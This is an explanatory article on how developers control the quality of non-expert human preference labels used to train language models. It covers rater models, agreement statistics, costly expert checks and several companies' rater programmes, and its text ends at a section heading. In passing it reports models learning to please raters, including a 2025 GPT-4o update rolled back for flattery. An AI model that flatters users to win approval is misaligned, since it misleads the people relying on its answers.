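# Quality control of non-expert human feedback for training language models, and the role of costly expert verification

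## How human judgments become a training signal

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The trained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully, truthfully or civilly. To change that, developers show people the model's answers, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

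A rater is anyone who judges model outputs for training, whether a paid contractor, a crowdworker who does small tasks through an online platform, a volunteer, or a user who clicks on one of two replies. Most raters are non-experts, meaning they have no professional knowledge of the subject they judge (a nurse may be an expert on wound care and a non-expert on tax law). Developers can use them because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Judging can still be hard, because a rater may be tired or rushed, know too little about the subject, or believe a false answer because it is fluent. The developer usually sees only the recorded choice. Quality control means working out which choices to trust. The obvious way is to ask an expert, but that costs too much to do for every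 choice.

### From one choice to a trained model

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and supplies a draft. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. A rater reads both and picks the polite one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

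Much of the rater's judgment is lost before training begins. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to a choice between A and B. The label "chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the alternative shown, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later systems. To get more comparisons from each reading, the team had raters rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

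The label then goes into a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. Call the scores r(polite) and r(curt), and their difference d. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose the reward model initially scores the curt answer half a point higher than the polite one, so d = −0.5. Then σ(d) is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97, and the training step raises the polite answer's score and lowers the curt answer's. If the polite answer had already led by two points, the loss would have been 0.13 and the adjustment about a fifth as large. Each label changes the scores very little, but the reward model is trained on tens of thousands of them, and together they shape it.

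In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. No rater reads the answers written at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 training prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The choice about the professor's email therefore also affects replies to landlords and employers, through whatever features of the polite answer the reward model has learned to score highly, and mistaken choices spread the same way.

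### The shorter route

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward r, the language model that best trades reward against the drift penalty has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π*(y|x) is the probability that this ideal model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the model before preference training, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Solving for the reward gives

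r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The loss above depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. The remaining terms are probabilities that any language model can compute for a given answer. The developer can therefore replace the reward scores with these probabilities and train the language model directly on the preference labels.

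In the professor's email example, DPO raises the probability of the polite answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the curt one, making larger updates when the current ranking of the two contradicts the label. The main practical difference for quality control is that RLHF first trains a separate scorer on the raters' labels, which a developer can test on expert-checked pairs before reinforcement learning begins, while DPO trains the language model directly on the labels.

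### What the formula assumes about raters

Both routes rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank players from wins and losses. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

If answers A and B have equal reward scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half. If A's score is 1.39 higher, the probability is 0.8. Conversely, if 80% of raters choose A, the implied score difference is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

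Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what must be true for raters to behave like this. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases is an independent random draw from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on zero. This last condition matters for quality control because it means that raters' biases have no common direction, so the formula doesn't account for mistakes that most raters share.

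Other assumptions fail more visibly. The model gives each answer a single score, which rules out circular preferences, but majority preferences can be circular even when each rater is consistent. If one rater orders three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the violations of the model, and adds that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal the distinct types of rater behind a mixed dataset. Practitioners mostly know this and use the formula anyway. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, treats the formula as a smooth approximation to labels that are noisy and partly circular.

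The data are also sparse. Sun and colleagues observe that each answer in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so no other labels on the same pair can outweigh a wrong one. The reward model can correct for the error only by generalising from labels on similar prompts and answers.

### Careless raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modelled carelessness in the simplest possible way. On each pair, a rater pays attention with probability η (the Greek letter eta), which they call the commitment level. An attentive rater prefers answer A with probability p, the share of the whole population of careful raters who would do so. An inattentive rater flips a coin. The chance of seeing a label for A is then

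ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

If p = 0.8 and η = 0.6, the observed probability is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68. A developer who applies the Bradley-Terry formula to it infers a reward difference of log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, instead of the 1.39 that careful labels would have given. Answer A still ranks higher, which is enough for choosing between answers. But the difference is almost halved, which in reinforcement learning has roughly the effect of making the drift penalty almost twice as strong.

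A developer who knows η can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed deviation from one half by η. This also multiplies the sampling error by 1/η. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, restoring the lost precision takes about 1/η² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many for η = 0.6. That figure is exact for evenly matched answers. At p = 0.8 it rises to 3.8, because the observed rate of 0.68 is closer to one half than 0.8 is, and yes-or-no outcomes vary most at one half. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same scaling for a noise-corrected version of DPO, under simplifying assumptions about the language model. In its analysis, a share ε of labels is flipped at random and the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). A coin flip contradicts the careful judgment half the time, so ε = (1 − η)/2 and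 the factor is again 1/η.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of short video clips, already assumed a 10% chance that the human answered at random (η = 0.9). It did so because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is clearly better.

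*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers another model of low commitment, in which carelessness multiplies the reward difference by a number between 0 and 1, so close calls suffer more than obvious ones. On a pair where 99% of careful raters agree, a coin-flipping rater with η = 0.6 picks the favoured answer 79% of the time, while a rater with a multiplier of 0.6 picks it 94% of the time. Tests with easy questions will therefore catch the coin-flipper far sooner.

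### Random error, systematic error and taste

Random errors, such as coin flips, fall in either direction and cancel in large samples. Systematic errors are mistakes that many raters make in the same direction. Take a set of pairs in which the shorter answer is better and 80% of careful raters say so. If raters flip a coin on 40% of these pairs, the shorter answer wins 68% of the labels, as above. If they instead pick the longer answer on that 40% without reading it, the shorter answer wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. This reverses the ranking, and more labels from the same raters would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

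Raters do lean this way to some extent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule of preferring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, a research dataset of rated conversations, where coin flips would reproduce 50%. Part of that lean may be sound judgment, since longer answers often contain more detail that people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) raises this caveat about its own attempt to remove the effect. Confidence is a less ambiguous case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater who cannot check an answer may reward its assured tone even when the content is wrong. Such a rater can be fully committed in the sense of η, because the commitment model measures attention. If most careful non-experts believe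 the same false claim, their error is part of p, and raising η to 1 makes the data worse.

Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ, which is neither kind of error. For example, one student may want a draft email and another a single line of advice, though both label with care. When p is 0.8, one in five careful labels goes to answer B, and none of those labels is mistaken. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that preference data usually have no "true label" against which to grade a rater.

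Differences in taste and careless rating can produce the same pattern of labels. Suppose 70% of labels on some group of pairs favor answer A. All the raters may have been careful, with 30% of them preferring B. Or perhaps every careful rater would choose A, but the raters paid attention only 40% of the time and guessed otherwise, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.7. Two raters drawn at random agree 58% of the time in either case. One cheap way to help tell the cases apart is a self-consistency check, which shows a rater the same item twice and compares the two labels. A careful rater with a settled taste nearly always repeats the choice, while one who pays attention 40% of the time repeats it only about 70% of the time. The check assumes that raters have settled tastes, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes. It also misses systematic error, because someone who always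 picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and an expert, give the same label. It is easy to misread because some agreement arises by chance. Suppose two raters each judge 100 answers as harmful or harmless. Each flags 10 as harmful, but they have only 4 of those in common. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flags, so the agreement rate is 88%. Two people who each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

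Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For preference labels, chance agreement is normally near one half, because the better answer appears equally often on either side of the screen. The 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported among their raters would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.45, which is higher than the 0.33 for the 88% agreement, even though the raw percentage is lower.

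Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Unlike kappa in its basic form, it allows for any number of raters and for missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count a four-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. Some studies instead report the correlation for the average of several raters, which is higher. For example, a correlation of 0.5 for one rater becomes 0.8 for the mean of four.

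All of these statistics compare people with people. Raters who always choose the longer answer reach a kappa of 1.

### Why verification is costly

Checking whether a label is sound requires a source outside the pool of raters. In some fields a program can do this, for example by comparing a sum with its known result or confirming that every sentence of a poem starts with the required letter. In other fields the check usually requires an expert's judgment. Costly verification means any such check that is too expensive to use on every label.

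The two main ways developers stretch expert judgment are gold questions and spot checks. A gold question is an item with a known answer that the developer mixes, unmarked, into ordinary work. It takes expert effort to write but can then test many raters. For preference labels, one response must be so clearly better that taste plays no part, which tends to make the question easy. A rater with η = 0.6 will fail about one such question in five, but a careful non-expert may pass them all and still be unable to tell which of two tax answers is right. In a spot check, an expert verifies a random sample of a rater's actual work. This covers hard items too, but every item checked takes expert time.

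Expert verification is expensive partly because experts earn more and partly because checking an answer can take much longer than reading it. The contractors in the 2017 experiments needed only three to five seconds per comparison, because they watched clips of one or two seconds and could see at once which robot moved better. A page of legal advice with six citations takes a few minutes to read and compare. To verify it, someone has to look up all six cases and see whether they support the claims, and plausible errors take the longest to rule out. If a rater needs three minutes for a comparison and an expert needs thirty at four times the hourly pay, one check costs as much as forty labels, and checking just 5% of the labels triples the bill. Lambert puts even a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

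Liu and colleagues also point out that a company with the budget for experts to spot-check enough of each rater's work could hire those experts to label the data instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

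## What developers and platforms report about collecting feedback

In OpenAI's early attempts to train language models on human preferences, hired raters often disagreed with the researchers. For the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers bought labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They sent Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. Scale's raters then picked the best of four candidate texts, so guessing would have matched a researcher's choice 25% of the time. The raters matched it 38% of the time when the texts had to strike a given emotional tone, and 46% when they had to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit. The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the post, and the model learned to copy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues,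 2020) later reported that the raters thought the resulting summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

That second paper describes how OpenAI changed its procedure, and it is still one of the most detailed public accounts of how a developer manages raters. There are comparable accounts of four other programmes: OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), Anthropic's first assistant (2022), Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets (from 2023). These programmes differ most in how they chose raters and what they did when raters disagreed.

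### Choosing raters

For the 2020 summarization project, the OpenAI researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters and talked through disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through the freelance site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Every recruit completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these immediately learned which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept recruits who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' own judgments. They then ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls about disputed items, and dismissed the lowest performers.

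Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale for InstructGPT, which had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including controversial and sensitive subjects. Candidates took a four-part test. They flagged text that might cause strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the third, but their final choice was subjective. No part tested knowledge of a subject such as medicine or law.

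It is hard to tell what the screening achieved. To see whether outsiders would like the trained model, the team also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened ones, so the figures do not support the idea that screening made the labels more uniform. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better judgment, however, and a test that favours people alert to offence in different cultures might well produce a more varied group.

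Anthropic did not use an entrance test to choose its raters, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It opened the task to US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, who held the site's "master" qualification. It then read the conversations that the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data had with the model, and kept the people whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. It gave recruits from Upwork a similar light check. Anthropic spot-checked the raters' writing rather than their labels because writing is much easier to assess, and because people who write well and ask interesting questions probably judge answers well too.

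When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63%, a kappa of roughly 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. They described this as poor compared with OpenAI's figures. It doesn't quite refute the conjecture about good writers, since nobody measured how the bad writers would have done. Twenty people produced 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, which is enough for one person's habits to influence the reward model.

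*HelpSteer* (2023) describes NVIDIA's first dataset, which came from about 200 US raters who took a short course ending in a test on 35 sample responses. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues engaged about 1,000 US raters through Scale. The team used simple filters to remove prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the raters did not know programming and could not be expected to read other languages. This prevents uninformed labels on those prompts without using expert time, but it leaves the resulting reward model with no human judgments on code to learn from.

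Meta's account is less detailed. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over 1.4 million comparisons, far more than the other programmes. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, Chalkidis found that the *Llama 2* paper describes tests of grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and judgment on sensitive topics. The paper mentions these tests in connection with the people who wrote example answers, and it is unclear whether the people who supplied preference labels also took them. Chalkidis found no figure for the number of raters.

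### Instructions, interface and pay

An expert who checks a label has to know what the rater was asked to do. During training, InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under the training instructions, a rater should prefer an answer that solves the user's problem but contains a small factual slip to one that is accurate but of little use. The evaluation instructions call for the opposite choice. An expert who later checked the training labels for accuracy would count many such choices as errors, even though the raters had followed their instructions. OpenAI also dropped a question about whether an answer was potentially harmful, because it forced raters to speculate about how the text might be used.

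Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuition about what was "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that a varied crowd would do as well as a smaller and more carefully checked dataset. It told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. They often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with a single click. Because this error was systematic, collecting more labels would not have removed it.

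The trained reward model had a related weakness. In the worst case the researchers found, it scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave wrong numbers of electors much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written both answers by hand, so the pair was unlike the training data, but a non-expert rater would also need help judging such a pair.

OpenAI designed its summarization interface to catch problems that a quick comparison misses. Raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, because an ambiguous summary can look clear to someone who has just read the post. After seeing the post, they compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from certain that one was better to certain that the other was. HelpSteer2 raters instead scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence,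 complexity and verbosity. They scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which the team found made the scores more consistent and careless work less likely. The team used two answers per prompt, down from four in the first HelpSteer, to reduce the mental load on raters.

In Meta's interface, the rater wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Helpfulness and safety had separate instructions. Meta used the grade to set a margin m in the reward model's loss, −log σ(d − m), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the other's and m is larger for stronger preferences. If the chosen answer leads by one point, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that the margin improved the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness,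 mostly on pairs that were easy to separate. The margin also makes a rater's mistake more harmful when the rater marks a strong preference. Anthropic also collected preference strength, but discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

OpenAI paid its summarization raters by the hour. Anthropic paid by the hour on Upwork and by the task on MTurk. It found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, but MTurk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the datasets.

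### One label or several

OpenAI's summarization team usually collected one label per comparison. To monitor quality, it drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, so several raters labelled the same items. The researchers used this overlap to estimate how often each rater agreed with the others and to show raters where they differed. They also labelled some items themselves. To detect gradual changes in raters' standards, they included pairs from the same two sources in most batches and tracked how often raters preferred one source, which stayed about constant.

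The overlap also let Stiennon and colleagues test how much extra labels would help. A single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels did so 77% of the time. If three raters each had an independent 72% chance of matching on every item, their majority would match 81% of the time. The four-point gap may come partly from mistakes that raters share, partly from very hard items on which everyone is close to guessing, and partly from inconsistency in the researchers' own labels. The team judged that the improvement was not worth tripling the cost per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons.

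That can work because training on many labels averages out some of the crowdworkers' random error, which is part of what a second and third rater would do, though it does not remove their preference for dead links. In Anthropic's sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels.

The summarization paper also contains the closest thing in these accounts to a direct test of quality control. Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than discarding them, and excluding workers with poorer agreement did not help either. These workers had already passed paid training in a programme that dismissed its weakest members, so the result might be different for a pool that included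 real spammers.

At least three raters scored every response in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, and two more were added when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Responses averaged 3.41 raters, so about one in five needed the extra two. The team kept the three scores closest to one another. Scale AI removed raters who seemed untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with the rest, and put each annotation through at least two human reviews. NVIDIA then dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. By the end, about half of all annotations had been removed. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection, and to 0.791 after the last cut.

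The team also clarified its guidelines on unclear cases, which should improve the judgments themselves, but some of the gain comes from selecting which ratings to keep. If five raters answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three must give the same answer, and a developer who keeps only those three will get perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is much milder in HelpSteer2, because its scale has five points and its rule applied to only one response in five, but those were the responses that lowered kappa. The final cut also raises agreement by selection, and more obviously. Wang and colleagues chose a lenient threshold for it because disagreement can reflect taste as well as misunderstanding.

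A Llama 3 reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The same base model reached 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data, even though Anthropic's dataset is many times larger. The filtering alone can't be credited for these differences, because HelpSteer2 also had newer and better answers to judge, a different mix of prompts, and numerical scores instead of Anthropic's choices between pairs.

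Meta's results show that labels are weakest when the rater sees little difference between two answers. The safety reward model agreed with the rater on 94.3% of pairs where one answer was rated "significantly better", 76.3% where it was "better", 65.7% where it was "slightly better", and 55.3% at the lowest grade, which is close to guessing. *Llama 2* also reports that raters agreed with each other more on distinct pairs than on similar ones. For Llama 3, Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes having raters edit their chosen answer to improve it, so that some comparisons had three ranked versions, with the edited answer on top. A rater who can write a better answer has shown more understanding of the task than one who only picks between answers, although fluent editing doesn't guarantee factual knowledge.

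### Reading the agreement figures

| Programme | Raters | Labels per item | Agreement among raters | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | – | usually 1 | 72% | 77% on one subset, about 73% over the training data |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | – | 72.6% | soft cutoff of 75% at screening |
| Anthropic assistant, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | about 20 produced some 80% of the data | 1, in the rater's own conversation | – | about 63% |
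| Meta, *Llama 2* | – | – | higher on distinct pairs | – |
| NVIDIA HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | about 1,000 | 3.41 on average | kappa 0.465, later 0.791 | – |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the projects. Within the summarization project alone, under one set of instructions, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Anthropic's 63% comes from open-ended conversation, where people have more to disagree about than in a summary of under 48 tokens.

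The researchers' own judgments were not a firm standard either. On the subset where OpenAI's raters agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (the margins of error overlap). When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their disagreement therefore came from things that discussion can settle, such as an overlooked detail or a different reading of the instructions, though some researchers may have agreed out of politeness. Expert checks that rely on discussion need at least two experts and take more time.

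The InstructGPT team divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the held-out group. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters, including any mistakes they shared, rather than one person's quirk.

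Apart from OpenAI's filtering trials, none of these programmes reports changing one check while holding the others fixed. OpenAI's improvement after 2019 coincided with new instructions, paid training, constant contact, a new interface and larger models. The papers therefore describe what careful developers do, but don't show which practices improved the results.

### What developers disclosed later

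Developers have published less detail about how they collect feedback since 2023. Chalkidis searched the published documents of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions, and found most of the answers in the early papers. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contain nothing on how the companies selected or prepared raters. In the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta says only that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data and used classifiers based on language models to pick good prompts and responses. Chalkidis calls the survey a working paper, and it can't cover practices that companies never wrote down. Developers have commercial reasons to keep successful methods private and few reasons to publicise failures, so the available accounts probably make the practice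 look better than it is.

Lambert, a practitioner, similarly writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He identifies NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. The latest dataset in the series, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), covers a range of tasks and languages, whereas HelpSteer2 was limited to English and excluded code.

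In the fuller accounts from 2025, language models usually do most of the labelling, and people check or guide them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models label pairs under the same guideline as the human raters. With each new pair, the model receives up to eight similar pairs from a human-verified "gold" set, and notes on the kind of task, how objective and how controversial it is, and what a good answer should have. One verified label can therefore influence thousands of automatic ones, even if it is wrong.

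*TaP* (2025) presents a method for generating preference data automatically and uses people to audit the results. On 300 samples, with ties allowed, human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Human raters and language models agreed around 80% of the time, and 90.33% at best, while language models consistently agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The paper takes this agreement as a sign that the automatic labels are reliable. But models that share a bias would agree just as closely, and many of them were trained on similar text.

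### Contractors, crowds, volunteers and users

Managed contractors allow the widest range of checks, because the developer knows who they are and keeps them for months. The developer can test them before hiring, give them questions with known answers and repeated items, explain mistakes, have an expert inspect their work, and dismiss them. These checks take money and staff time. They also give contractors a strong reason to learn what the researchers like, which raises agreement with the researchers whether or not they are right.

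Open crowd platforms let a developer reach hundreds of people within hours. The developer can use attention checks, gold questions (which researchers have tested on the platform Prolific) and several judgments per item. Measuring an individual worker's reliability is harder. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants respect their users' ability to decide for themselves, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses. Each response got 5.2 assessments on average, so a typical worker did only about ten. If a worker's true agreement rate is 70%, the rate observed on ten items will commonly fall anywhere between 55% and 85%.

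That study included attention checks and asked the workers to explain the problems they found, but individual scores still agreed only weakly with the average of the other workers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.32). OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the average of the workers (0.58). When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the workers differed, the researchers tended to side with o3 and suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time. This is only an impression, because the researchers had no independent answer key, but it is consistent with the fact that attention checks catch workers who don't read the material and miss those who read it without knowing the subject.

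In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) attribute the quality problem to how platforms organise work. Sites like MTurk split jobs into tasks that take seconds and pay little, which makes output fast and cheap but encourages workers to hurry. Freelance sites such as Upwork offer longer projects and better pay, and produce less data but of higher quality. They add that tighter control and larger rewards can crowd out workers' interest in the task, so that the developer has to keep raising both. One of their main pieces of evidence is a classic experiment in which preschool children who had been promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time. This result may not apply to contract raters, who probably had less interest in comparing chatbot answers to begin with.

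Volunteers have that interest from the start. Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, is the best-known example, and votes on question-and-answer sites are a larger source. Meta's reward-model data included about 1.04 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, where readers vote on answers to technical and other questions, and about 75,000 from Reddit votes. Meta saw no harm from adding public datasets to its own and kept them. The community checks the answers, since many people see the same answer and some of them know the subject. However, a developer cannot assign volunteers dull or unpleasant items, or control who votes or why.

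Unlike other raters, the people who use a product know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess the intention behind a customer's prompt. Products collect feedback from users through thumbs up and down, an occasional choice between two replies, or, on public sites like Chatbot Arena, votes. But users have no duty to be careful, and developers cannot train them and would annoy them by asking the same question twice. That leaves developers with statistical screening, such as looking for accounts with odd patterns, and comparison with labels from elsewhere. Users may also reward what pleases them, a danger that became public when OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in 2025. Lambert mentions a related worry from the researcher John Schulman, that whoever writes a prompt should perhaps not judge the answers, because they may favour flattery. Anthropic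 and Meta both had the same person write the prompt and judge the answers.

Users also give feedback without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 300 conversations between people and chatbots and kept 223 after removing non-English and offensive ones. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the 223. People rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, and pointed out an error 31 times, in 18 cases with a correction. They expressed approval only 9 times, which means that silence cannot be counted as approval. The imbalance makes sense, because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

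Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a language model look for such feedback automatically. Of the 134 passages it marked, 58 matched the manual annotation, a precision of 43%, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its apparent mistakes were debatable. The method produced about 174,000 examples from a collection of a million conversations. Models trained on the positive examples beat their untrained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons by a human judge. The untrained versions were a weak baseline because they were raw text predictors that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and models trained on almost any decent set of dialogues might have beaten them.

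### Buying specialists

As models improve, general readers can spot fewer of their mistakes, so developers have reason to look for raters with professional knowledge. Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit specialists for AI companies, compete for this work with Scale and Prolific. Prolific's *Training data from verified domain experts* advertises preference pairs from over 300,000 verified participants in more than 38 countries. Customers can select participants by over 300 attributes, including expertise, and the company promises the first pairs within hours. These are a vendor's claims about its supply of raters, and the page gives no error rates. Verifying that a rater is a nurse doesn't establish that the rater judged carefully or that the question lay within nursing.

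Lambert describes buying such data from vendors, who are short of good raters and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers must book work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A typical smaller contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches, when both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. A team whose training system isn't ready by then must keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. He adds that, outside preference labels, the main use of human data has shifted to writing prompts and to hard tasks at the edge of what models can do.

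The vendor's name is little help in judging quality. Scale supplied the raters with whom OpenAI's researchers agreed 38% of the time in 2019, some of those who did much better in 2020 and 2022, and the thousand who annotated HelpSteer2. These projects differed largely in what the customer asked for and checked.

Both data companies and raters have broken the rules of these contracts. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that some have listed firms as customers that never worked with them. He gives no names or counts. Developers mention problems with raters only in passing in their own reports. Anthropic banned a small number of MTurk workers for very poor data, and found quality considerably lower when it tried the general and international MTurk workforce, though it relied on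 spot checks rather than a systematic study. Scale removed "untrusted" raters from HelpSteer2, but the number removed is not reported.

The newer form of cheating is to have a language model do the work, and Santy and colleagues cite studies which found crowdworkers doing this to finish faster. The style may reveal it in written tasks, but not in preference labels, which take a single click. A language model will also pass most attention checks and easy gold questions. Agreement rates don't reveal the cheating either. If language models agree with one another over 90% of the time, as they did in *TaP*, raters who secretly consult them will look more reliable than honest raters who disagree, and a rule that keeps the closest scores will tend to keep the cheaters' scores.

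## Studies of how reliable non-expert raters are

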